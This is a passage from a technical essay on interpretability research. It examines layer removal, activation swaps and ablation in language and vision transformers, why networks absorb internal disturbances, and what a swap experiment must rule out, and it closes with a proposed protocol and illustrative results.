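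Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the usual practice of normalising before each step, known as Pre-LN. With σ for the spread of the numbers in the stream, the derivative of a step is

change in output per change in input = I + (derivative of the step's function) × (derivative of Norm)

where I, the identity matrix, stands for plain copying, and the last factor shrinks roughly as 1/σ. As the stream grows, the second term fades and the derivative approaches that of a copy. They observed this in the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B.

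A layer whose derivative is near I can still matter, however. A layer that added the same long vector to every input would have a derivative of exactly I, and the network might depend on that vector. Early layers matter more because all the later layers compute from what they add. Growth alone doesn't explain this, since an addition of length 1 counts equally in the final sum whichever layer makes it.

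Sun, Song and colleagues removed single layers from large Pre-LN models (Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek) and found that many layers beyond the eighteenth made little difference. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each addition (Post-LN), the late layers were essential and the early ones expendable. BERT-Large differs from the other models in many other ways too, so they trained two small language models that differed only in where they normalised, and found the same contrast. This is good evidence that normalisation affects which layers are removable. But they tested the large Pre-LN models on MMLU, the test on which Gromov and colleagues had found late layers least necessary.

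The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer l by √l to slow the stream's growth. Sun, Song and colleagues report that it improved training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but *SpanNorm* (2026) finds that it did worse than ordinary Pre-LN in a 5-billion-parameter model. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) finds that models use their late layers more if training starts with a shallow network and gradually adds layers, with or without LayerNorm Scaling.

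Experiments with much deeper networks support a weaker version of the explanation. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a design with a wider residual stream was still improving at 512. The deepest models were trained only once, but the results suggest that Pre-LN eventually wastes added layers. However, 256 layers is several times the depth of the models in the pruning studies, so adding layers before training can still improve a model at depths where removing one after training does little harm.

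### Removing an addition and replacing it

Most of these experiments removed what a layer adds, whereas a swap replaces it with what the same layer added for another input. To compare the two, write the addition for input x as

u(x) = c + v(x)

where c is the average over inputs and v(x) is the part specific to x. Let C be the squared length of c, and V the average squared length of v(x). If the donor is an unrelated input, the average squared change in the stream is

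removal: C + V

mean-substitution: V

swap: 2V

If C is 9 and V is 1, removal changes the stream by 10 and a swap changes it by only 2. The layer's output might then be easy to replace with another input's even if the layer can't be removed, as with the registers. If C is 0, a swap changes the stream twice as much as removal does.

The mean squared change from a swap, 2V, is never more than twice the change from a deletion, C + V, so a layer that can be removed because its addition is tiny should tolerate a swap too. This doesn't follow if the layer can be removed for another reason, such as a test that doesn't need its information or later components that compensate for its absence. A harmless deletion therefore doesn't establish that a swap would be harmless. Damage from deleting an early layer also doesn't show that its addition had to match the input.

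In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues came closer to swapping one input's internal state for another's. They replaced the entire residual stream at one token position, after one layer, with its average over many examples and positions. When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic question, the replacement changed the answer's probabilities in the first half of the network but had little effect in the second half, even though the question's tokens still pass through those layers.

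Training shapes the late vectors at the question's tokens anyway, probably because a language model learns to predict every next token, including those in the question, and late layers refine these predictions. The experiment scored only the answer, so it didn't measure this use. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models that didn't have to predict the question, the models used more of their layers on the answer.

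This explanation doesn't transfer easily to registers. Parodi and colleagues replaced them after every block, so the other tokens could not have collected what they needed from the image's own registers early on. Late layers also contribute in DINOv3, where classification accuracy emerges only in the last two. There is also less evidence on removing layers from vision models. According to *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), no known earlier study compared, across architectures and kinds of image, how well pretrained vision models tolerate the removal of single attention and feed-forward steps without any repair. For registers, it would be more useful to measure C and V for each block's addition. A large C and a small V would mean that twelve layers had changed the register a great deal, in almost the same way for every image.

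## How do networks absorb disturbances to their internal states?

Shuffling registers between images barely changed the DINO scores but did change the patch vectors. In the small DINOv2 with registers, the cosine similarity between a patch's normal and altered vectors was 0.952. A cosine this close to 1 can still correspond to a sizeable change, as it can for the conditioning vectors of diffusion models.

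### How far the patches moved

We can split an altered vector into a part that points along the original and a part at right angles to it. The ratio of their lengths is

perpendicular ÷ parallel = √(1 − cos²) / cos

| Small model | Registers | Cosine | Angle | Perpendicular ÷ parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Shuffled | 0.998 | 4° | 6% |
| DINOv2 with registers | Shuffled | 0.952 | 18° | 32% |
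| DINOv2 with registers | Zeros | 0.605 | 53° | 132% |
| DINOv3 | Zeros | 0.584 | 54° | 139% |

Parodi and colleagues took these vectors after the network's final normalisation, which gives them similar lengths, so the angle captures most of the change. The cosines summarise many patches, and the vectors for some patches may have turned much further than the cosines indicate.

A 6% change in DINOv3 needs little explanation. But in DINOv2, the patches gained a component perpendicular to their original direction, about a third as long as the component along it, and segmentation scores still fell by only 0.1 points. Perhaps the segmentation probe doesn't respond to most of that change. The layers may also have removed part of the disturbance, which the final cosine wouldn't show because it measures only what remained.

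### What a linear readout ignores

The segmentation probe turns each patch vector v into 21 scores, one per class, and picks the highest:

scores = Wv + b

W has 21 rows of 384 numbers. Adding a disturbance δ to v changes the scores by Wδ, which is zero if δ is perpendicular to all 21 rows. At least 363 independent directions meet this condition, and a disturbance of any size along them leaves the scores unchanged.

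On average, a random disturbance spreads its squared length evenly over the 384 dimensions. About 5.5% of the squared length (21/384) falls in the 21 directions that affect the scores, so the disturbance's length in those directions is about 23% of its total length. In DINOv2, the sideways part has length 0.32 when the parallel part has length 1. If it were random, it would contribute a length of only about 0.075 in the directions that affect the scores.

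A disturbance changes the predicted class only if it moves the patch vector across the boundary with another class. The distance to that boundary is called the margin. A random disturbance of length 0.32 typically moves a vector by 0.32/√384, or about 0.016, towards or away from any one boundary, so a patch 0.05 from its nearest boundary would almost always keep its class. But a disturbance aimed straight at that boundary could change the class with a length of only about 0.05. In 384 dimensions, a random disturbance must typically be about 20 times as long as a targeted one to move a vector equally far towards a boundary.

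The classification probe has 1,000 rows, enough to respond to all 384 dimensions, so only the margins can protect its predictions. (Its input is the [CLS] token, and Parodi and colleagues report cosines only for patches.)

Correspondence also depends on every dimension, because it compares whole patch vectors. But if all the patches in both views shift by the same vector c, the difference between patch a in one view and patch b in the other doesn't change:

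(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

Some of the swap's effect could cancel in this way because all the patches in an image attend to the same registers. The cancellation would be incomplete when the two views receive registers from different donors.

### Why a swap differs from random noise

Swapping registers affects the patches through attention. Within an attention head, all the patches in an image attend to the same four registers with different weights, so the swap probably changes the patches along a few shared directions.

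The effective rank of the patches, which estimates how many directions they spread over, suggests that this happens when the registers are zeroed. Zeroing raised it only from 8.7 to 11.3 in the small DINOv2 with registers, and from 4.0 to 5.1 in DINOv3. If zeroing had moved each patch equally far in its own random direction, the figure for DINOv2 would have been roughly 60 or more, by a rough calculation. Parodi and colleagues don't report the effective rank after a shuffle, but a shuffle affects the patches by the same route.

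If the changes lie in ten directions and the probe responds to all ten, the whole disturbance can affect the scores, not just 5.5% of it. The calculation for random noise therefore shows how a large change could be harmless, but doesn't establish that the swap was harmless for this reason. Multiplying the measured changes in the patches by W and comparing the results with the margins would test this.

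### Flat regions and sharp boundaries

The layers before the readout can also shrink a disturbance. Researchers have studied this mainly in language models by altering one token's vector at an early layer, running the remaining layers as usual, and measuring how much the output changes.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, gave GPT-2 small short pieces of text and rotated the last token's vector in random directions without changing its length. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution, they found no such flat region, or plateau. (The 40 degrees can't be compared with the 18 degrees in DINOv2, because one is the size of the disturbance when it enters the network and the other is what remains at the end.)

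Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually from one real vector to another. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the last token's vector after the first layer of each run. They then ran prompt A with the mixture

A + α(B − A)

in place of its own vector, for 50 values of α between 0 and 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". Qwen2-0.5B's output hardly changed at first, changed sharply partway through, then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues describe the flat parts as stable regions separated by a boundary. For a pair that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate, which they take as a sign that both vectors lie in one region. But they divided each change by the total change for that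 pair, so the curves alone don't show how small the total was.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. Models with random weights showed an almost straight line, so the regions come from training. Janiak and colleagues found similar behaviour in several other model families but not in Gemma. A later study that used rotations instead of straight-line mixtures found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, so the exception may depend on the version or the method.

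At α = 1, this experiment swaps the whole vector at one token, and the output changes to suit prompt B. A stable region therefore protects the output from small disturbances around a vector, but not from a donor's vector that lies in another region. We could run the same test on registers from two images. Since the full swap is harmless for registers, we would expect the scores to stay flat as α rises to 1, as they would if both registers lay in one region.

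### Which directions matter?

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to some directions than to others. Moving a vector towards another real vector changed the output sooner than moving it towards an artificial one with similar statistics. This seemed to show that the model responds especially strongly to directions that correspond to features, the properties of the text it represents.

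The result did not hold up well. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out that moving from x towards another vector t adds a multiple of t − x, which also removes part of x. They instead moved x along the difference between two other vectors. Over about 2 million tokens, differences between real vectors had nearly the same effect as differences between artificial ones. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in the finding.

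Perturbations that removed part of the original vector changed the output more than those that didn't. A swap adds z′ − z, so it removes the receiver's own vector as well as adding the donor's. A plateau measured with unrelated noise may therefore overstate how well a network would tolerate a swap of the same size.

Lee and Heimersheim also found that noise spread evenly over all dimensions did less harm than noise that varied in the same way as real vectors. If real vectors varied mostly along 20 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, for example, evenly spread noise would put only 2.6% of its squared length along those 20, while noise that imitated the real variation would put most of it there.

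This difference helps explain a puzzling result about sparse autoencoders, which are small separate networks that rebuild a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2's vectors with these imperfect reconstructions changed its predictions much more than adding random errors of the same length did, and he called the reconstruction errors pathological. But his random errors were spread evenly across all directions. When Lee and Heimersheim compared the reconstructions with more realistic noise, most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied between layers.

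*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map can predict about half of a sparse autoencoder's error vector from the original vector. Such errors are not random, and they can repeatedly remove the same kind of content.

The size of a disturbance does not reliably predict its effect. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that, by one measure, disturbances in the most responsive directions changed next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as those in the least responsive directions. A targeted disturbance can also have a predictable effect. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average vector for English text from the average for Chinese text and added the difference to vectors from English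 text in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's most likely next token was then Chinese in 59% of cases.

### Normalisation and saturation

Normalisation may be a source of this robustness. As the residual stream grows, a disturbance of fixed size makes up a smaller part of the vector that later layers normalise.

But this kind of dilution reduces small and large disturbances by the same factor, so it can't produce a flat region followed by a jump. In the DINO experiment, new replacements after every block also renewed the disturbance before it could fade.

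Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, tested whether plateaus depend on normalisation by using a version of GPT-2 Large in which a linear operation had replaced it. The plateaus were almost identical to those in the ordinary model. The altered model had started out with normalisation and was then retrained, so other parts may have taken over its role, but a network evidently doesn't need normalisation to have plateaus.

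Saturation is a better candidate explanation. A component saturates when changes in its input no longer change its output. GPT-2's feed-forward neurons output nearly 0 for any strongly negative input, so moving an input from −3 to −2.5 makes almost no difference. The softmax in attention can saturate too. When one token already receives nearly all the attention, raising its score further barely changes the attention weights.

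Shinkle and Heimersheim tested which of these produces the plateaus by moving between two prompts as before and fixing one kind of output at its average over all the steps. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect, but fixing the feed-forward outputs removed the plateaus. The feed-forward outputs also responded weakly to changes within a plateau and strongly at its boundary, where more neurons switched on or off. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper.

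This is good evidence that feed-forward steps produce the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. But Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of neurons switched during a move that seemed to cross only one boundary, so a region's boundary isn't the threshold of a single neuron. Shinkle and Heimersheim altered only the last token, which no other token in GPT-2 can attend to. A swapped register affects the patches through attention, so we can use their experiment to infer how a patch might process the disturbance after receiving it, but not how much of it the patch receives.

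### Error correction for crowded features

Saturation can let a layer suppress small changes. Training might favour this if networks represent more features than their vectors have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Each feature has its own direction, but these can't all be perpendicular, so an active feature also produces a faint false signal for others.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√768, or 0.036. If 50 features are active with strength 1, a readout for an absent feature typically picks up a false signal of about √(50/768) = 0.26. These errors could accumulate if every layer passed them on. A feed-forward step that set readings below 0.5 to zero would remove most of them and also suppress small disturbances that an experimenter adds.

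Such a threshold should make a network more sensitive to a disturbance along one feature's direction than to an equally long disturbance spread over several features, each of which may stay below the threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this prediction in six language models. They rotated early vectors along pairs of directions and recorded how far they had to go before the output changed by a set amount. Let a₁ and b₁ be the distances needed along each direction alone, and a and b the parts of a mixture that is just large enough. They fitted the curve

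(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

If a₁ equals b₁, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a change along one direction. At p = 2 the factor is 1, so the network doesn't treat the two directions as special. A value above 2 means that it responds more to the individual directions than to their mixtures. The results for Gemma 2 9B were:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
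| Differences between texts with opposite properties | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The first row covers properties such as gender, verb tense and language, and its result held in all six models. But the effect is small. At the median of 2.30 for these directions, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% longer than a change along a single direction.

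Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their directions only approximate the model's real features, which would bring p closer to 2. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones. That makes their explanation plausible, but the artificial network has only two layers and differs from a language model in other ways.

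They also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a more general robustness unrelated to superposition. A reader of the first plateau report had already objected that its results would follow if a model worked correctly and represented features as directions, even without superposition. The fitted exponents partly answer this objection, since they show that some directions are special. But in preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also found some that didn't behave like features.

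### Correction towards which input?

Finlayson and colleagues propose more broadly that layers pull vectors towards the regions where vectors from natural text lie. They compared real vectors from three language models with artificial ones that had the same mean and the same pattern of variation. Real vectors usually grew slightly longer from one layer to the next, whereas the artificial ones often shrank at first, then grew at nearly the normal rate after several more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the artificial vectors into more natural regions.

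They also measured how much the layers stretched or compressed each part of the path between two vectors. Between real vectors, they usually found a barrier, a section of the path where a small step made an unusually large difference after the next few layers. They found no such barrier between artificial vectors. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that artificial vectors built from a sparse autoencoder's directions lacked the plateaus seen around real ones. The plateaus therefore depend on more than a vector's average statistics.

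The barriers seem useful for predicting what a model will do. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength of each change from English to Chinese so that it landed in the middle of the next region. The most likely token was still non-Chinese in 10.6% of cases on Wikipedia text, compared with 11.2% for the best fixed strength. On other web text, the figures were 6.6% and 8.2%. This modest improvement suggests that the regions are more than a way of describing the vectors.

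A return to normal growth shows that later layers treat an artificial vector more like an ordinary one, but not that they have recovered the right content. After a small disturbance, the nearest natural region is probably the original vector's own, so a pull towards it repairs the damage. A donor's vector is already natural, so the same pull would keep it where it is or move it closer to the donor's region, and would not restore the receiver's content.

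Absorption therefore probably does not explain why a network still works with the donor's register itself, but it could explain why the register's effects on the patches do little harm. Each patch keeps its own vector and receives a limited change through attention, which its later feed-forward steps might partly remove.

Nobody has reported whether the DINO patches recover in this way. To find out, one could swap the registers after a single block, restore the image's own registers after the next, and track the cosine between each patch vector and its direction in an undisturbed run through the remaining blocks. If the layers absorb the disturbance, the cosine should fall and then rise again. Random changes of the same size could serve as a comparison, but they would need to vary in the same directions as real patch vectors, because evenly spread noise would make the patches seem more robust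 than they are.

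## What must a swap experiment rule out before it shows that a representation is dispensable?

A swap may leave a network's score unchanged because the network doesn't need the input-specific content of the vector. But the score could also stay the same because it doesn't measure the damage, the donors are too similar to the receivers, or there are too few test images to detect a drop. A poor choice of replacement can also make dispensable content look necessary, as zeros did with the registers.

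Suppose a language model receives "The Colosseum is in", with one vector taken from its run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the usual reading, given in *PatchLens* (2026), is that the vector was sufficient to produce that answer. If nothing changes, the vector may still have held relevant information. DLR's latent codes, for example, held real solution steps that the answer stage didn't use. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't establish the other half of the usual reading, that the relevant information was somewhere else.

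### The replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or has to combine signals that never occurred together in training.

Only deletion shows that the network needs the content. To reduce spoofing as far as possible, Li and Janson replace the representation with whichever constant does the least damage. In the notation of the first section, it is

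a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( f(x, a), f(x, g(x)) )

where L measures how far the altered output is from the original one. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular x. No formula gives a*, so they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best single constant. Let D(a) be the average damage when every input receives the constant a. A swap with random donors uses many values of a, so its damage is the average of D(a) over the donors, which can't be smaller than the minimum of D(a).

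Li and Janson tested how much this matters by replacing single attention heads and feed-forward steps in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the table gives the damage from each replacement method as a multiple of the damage from the optimal constant. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from a more careful swap, in which the donor was the same sentence with different names (1 means the same order).

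| Replacement | Damage | Agreement with the careful swap |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Another prompt's value | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

For a typical component, then, most of the damage from an ordinary swap came from adding false information rather than from losing the original information. A harmful swap is thus only weak evidence that a network needs the content. A harmless swap is stronger evidence that it doesn't, because if random donors cause no loss on average, at least one donor's vector must work as well as the original vectors when every input receives it.

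An optimal constant would add little to the register experiment, because the plain average was already harmless. It would help with a representation whose average is implausible, such as one that is always near +1 or −1 and never near 0. However, the constant is fitted to one task and may contain whatever all the task's inputs share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible value might convey some false information.

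Adding noise requires the same care. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, damaged prompts either by adding strong random noise to the vectors of key words or by exchanging those words for similar ones, then restored one model component at a time to its undamaged value. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the strongest effect of restoring the feed-forward steps was two to five times as large with noise as with exchanged words. On GPT-2 small's name task, the two methods picked out different attention heads.

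Noise also disrupted heads that the experiment was meant to study. The name movers normally give 58% of their attention to the correct name. After noise, they gave 26% to the correct name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the name movers, the model's preference for the correct name recovered fully after a word swap but only by half after noise. They recommend swapping words rather than adding noise where possible.

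### The donor

A swap can test only what differs between the donor and the receiver. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swaps between them can show where a model represents the person, but not where it represents that the answer is a country, because that is true of both prompts.

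Donors that share the receiver's answer also dilute the measured loss. If a share s of the donors have the same answer as their receivers, and only the other donors do harm, then

measured loss = (1 − s) × loss with donors that have a different answer

With 1,000 equally common categories, s is 0.1%, which hardly matters. In a yes-or-no task it is about 50%, so random donors would hide half of the effect. An experiment can avoid this by choosing donors with different answers and running donors with the same answer separately as a comparison.

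The answer may not be the property that matters, though, and an experimenter can't list every property in advance. An input swap graph makes such a list unnecessary. The experimenter takes perhaps 100 inputs, swaps one component's vectors between every pair, and records how much each swap changes the output. Inputs that can exchange vectors without changing the output form a group, and whatever they have in common is a candidate for what the component represents.

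Suppose a program receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs a plus the last digit of b. One component stores that digit. Four inputs have b = 12, 32, 45 and 75. Swapping the component's value is harmless between 12 and 32 and between 45 and 75, but not between one pair and the other. We can tell from this grouping that the component stores the last digit. From the average over all swaps, we would learn only that a third of them were harmless.

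In GPT-2 small, the swap graph of one name mover head has groups that mostly match the name that correctly completes the sentence. Swapping only the head's queries instead produces two groups, which match the order of the names in the sentence. The same component can therefore respond to different properties depending on which part of it we swap.

Groups of swappable states can also form for uninteresting reasons. If a program outputs a × b, replacing b has no effect when a is 0, but putting that run's b into a run where a is not 0 may change the output. If a program outputs only whether a sum is odd or even, replacing a sum of 4 with 10 doesn't change the output. Comparing the full set of output probabilities, rather than just the top answer, makes such coincidences less likely.

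Parodi and colleagues averaged their scores over all donors, so a few kinds of donor, such as night scenes, could hurt performance without this being visible in the average. A swap graph of 100 photographs could show whether this happens, and would need 10,000 runs.

### Does the answer stay, or does it become the donor's?

We can score each swap twice, by how often the network keeps the receiver's answer and by how often it gives the donor's. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, losing the receiver's answer shows that the receiver's vector was necessary, and getting the donor's answer shows that the donor's vector was sufficient.

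Whether a swap does harm can depend on which inputs are the receiver and the donor. In the earlier example of two duplicate neurons, where either one is enough for the output "dog", a swap does harm only if the receiver has no dog and the donor has one. An experimenter who used only dog photographs as receivers would conclude that the swapped neuron was dispensable.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a clear case of transfer in their study of common and rare tokens. Each prompt consisted of five tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens, and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target next. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from another prompt, the donor. In the four models with at least 160 million parameters, the output became the donor's target at least 94% of the time, even when one prompt used common tokens and the other rare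 ones.

These representations have been called interchangeable, but that doesn't make them dispensable, because the swap replaced nearly every answer with the donor's. How common the tokens were didn't matter. Donors from the same frequency band and donors from another band transferred their answers at rates within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

Swapping in the first three layers never changed the output to the donor's target. The model may have kept the receiver's answer because attention hadn't yet moved the target to the last position, or the swap may have left the model unable to answer at all. Reporting how often the model still gave the receiver's answer would distinguish these two cases.

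### What the score can miss

Average accuracy can hide changes to individual answers. On the exam questions, swapping latent thoughts changed 17.9% of Llama 3's answers with no net loss in accuracy. Average accuracy can also hide changes that don't alter any answer. For example, a swap could cut the right category's lead over the runner-up from three logits to one without affecting accuracy.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and suggest comparing several measures. But if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any general damage weakens that preference, and the resulting change in the logit difference can look like an improvement.

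An experiment that measures probabilities can miss an effect when they are close to 0 or 1. One head in GPT-2 small normally makes the correct name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda restored it in a run on a damaged prompt, the correct name's probability started at only 3%, so it could fall by at most 3 points. It fell by 2.2, which was too little to meet their criterion for detecting a head, although the head did meet it when they measured the logit difference. The DINO retrieval test had a similar problem at the top of its scale.

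### How small a loss can the test exclude?

The small DINOv2's accuracy of 67.3% has a standard error of 0.47 points, calculated as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images.

That is the uncertainty of a single score. The swapped and unswapped runs use the same images, so the uncertainty of the difference depends on how many images switch between right and wrong. If b right answers become wrong and c wrong answers become right, then

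change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

standard error ≈ √(b + c) / n

With 500 switches among 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 points. With 2,000, it is 0.45.

An ordinary significance test asks whether the data are hard to reconcile with no change. Failing to find a significant loss is weak evidence that there was none, because a test on ten images would hardly ever find one. An equivalence test instead requires the data to rule out a loss that would matter. The experimenter chooses the largest acceptable loss, δ, in advance and claims that the swap is harmless only if

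change in accuracy − 1.645 × standard error > −δ

which allows a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a loss of δ. (This version tests only for losses. A claim that accuracy neither falls nor rises needs the matching condition on the other side.)

In the small DINOv3, shuffling the registers left accuracy at 62.0%. With δ at one point, the data exclude a loss of that size if fewer than about 3,700 of the 10,000 images switched between right and wrong. Parodi and colleagues don't report the number, but so many switches seem unlikely when the patch vectors barely changed, so the data probably exclude a one-point loss for this probe. Excluding a loss of 0.2 points would require fewer than about 150 switches. These figures account only for the choice of test images, not for variation from training the probe or drawing the shuffles.

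Parodi and colleagues' significance tests concern the effects of zeroing, and in interpreting one of them they confuse the two kinds of test. Zeroing the registers cost the small DINOv3 36.6 points and the larger one 36.5. They take the lack of a significant difference (p = 0.80) to confirm that the dependence is consistent across sizes. But each loss has a 95% interval of nearly two points either way, so the true losses could easily differ by two points.

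Bayat Makou and colleagues make a similar mistake when they treat a non-significant result as further evidence against specialisation. They took the connections that their algorithm had selected for only one frequency band, added them to a shared core, and compared the gain on that band with the gain on the others. When they replaced the missing connections with values from altered prompts, the band's advantage over the others in Pythia-410M was 1.6 points and statistically significant. When they used averages instead, the advantage was 6.8 points but not significant, because the test was less precise. With zeros the advantage vanished, but so did nearly all of the gain on every band, leaving little to compare. They handle the issue better elsewhere, when they state that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the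 model.

### One part or several

The result also depends on how much the experimenter replaces at once. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring feed-forward steps in GPT-2 XL and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of restoring each step alone. The strongest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the strongest sum for the three group sizes, respectively. So even if swapping each part alone is harmless, swapping them all together may not be, especially if the parts hold copies of the same information.

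Even for a fixed set of components, it matters which of their connections the experimenter alters. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the core of connections that their algorithm had selected for every frequency band. Accuracy was 12% to 62%, depending on the model, when only those connections stayed intact, and 51% to 99% when every connection leaving the same components stayed intact. In the register experiment, one could swap only what the registers send to [CLS] while the patches continue to receive the image's own registers. This would show whether the swap's direct effect on [CLS] and its effect through the patches cancel.

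### A positive control

A harmless swap is weak evidence that a representation is dispensable unless the same test can detect a harmful swap. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their test could do this by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer. They confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, then ran their full procedure, which detected the difference.

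A positive control should also affect the output by the same route as the representation being tested. The [CLS] token did not do this in the register experiment. Patches would be a better control for classification because, like registers, they reach the classifier only through attention. An experimenter can swap more and more patches between images until accuracy falls, to find out how much content must be lost before the test detects it.

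### A protocol for a new representation

Suppose a twelve-layer model sorts bird photographs into 200 species. It has an extra token whose final vector the classifier doesn't use, and we want to know whether the model needs that token's image-specific content.

1. State the claim before testing it. Here, it is that swapping the token after every layer lowers accuracy on 10,000 photographs by less than one point, with the classifier left as it is.
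2. Put each photograph's own vectors back into its run. Any change in the output would reveal an error in the code.
3. Swap increasing numbers of patches to check that the test can detect a loss of one point.
4. Replace the token with one from another species, one from the same species, the average and zeros. If the average does harm, look for an optimal constant.
5. Record every answer that switches, the change in the logit difference, and how often the model names the donor's species.
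6. Repeat the swap together with other tokens that may hold the same information, and make a swap graph for 100 photographs.

The main results might look like this:

| Replacement | Accuracy (%) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own vector | 80.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another species | 79.8 | 310 | 290 |
| Same species | 80.1 | 240 | 250 |
| Average | 79.9 | 280 | 270 |
| Zeros | 41.0 | 4,100 | 200 |

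The swap between species changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.24 and a lower limit of −0.6 points, which is within the margin. If the patch control worked, we can conclude that the model doesn't need this token's image-specific content to name the species to within one point of its usual accuracy. It does need a typical vector there. The 600 switched answers show that the content still influences individual outputs.

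Other results would permit different conclusions:

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Swaps, average and zeros all harmless | The model needs neither the content nor a typical vector for this score |
| Donors from another species harmful, and the model names the donor's species | The token carries information that can decide the answer |
| Donors from another species harmful, average harmless | The donor's content misleads the model, but the model can do without the token's own content |
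| Swap and average harmful, optimal constant harmless | The replacements caused the damage, and the model doesn't need the content for this score |
| Swap harmful, and no constant harmless | The model needs some of the token's content, even if its answers don't follow the donor |
| Swap harmless alone, but harmful when another token is swapped too | The two tokens may hold copies, or one may compensate for the other |
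| Possible loss extends beyond the margin | The test hasn't shown that the swap is harmless |
| Patch control also harmless | The test is too insensitive to support a conclusion |
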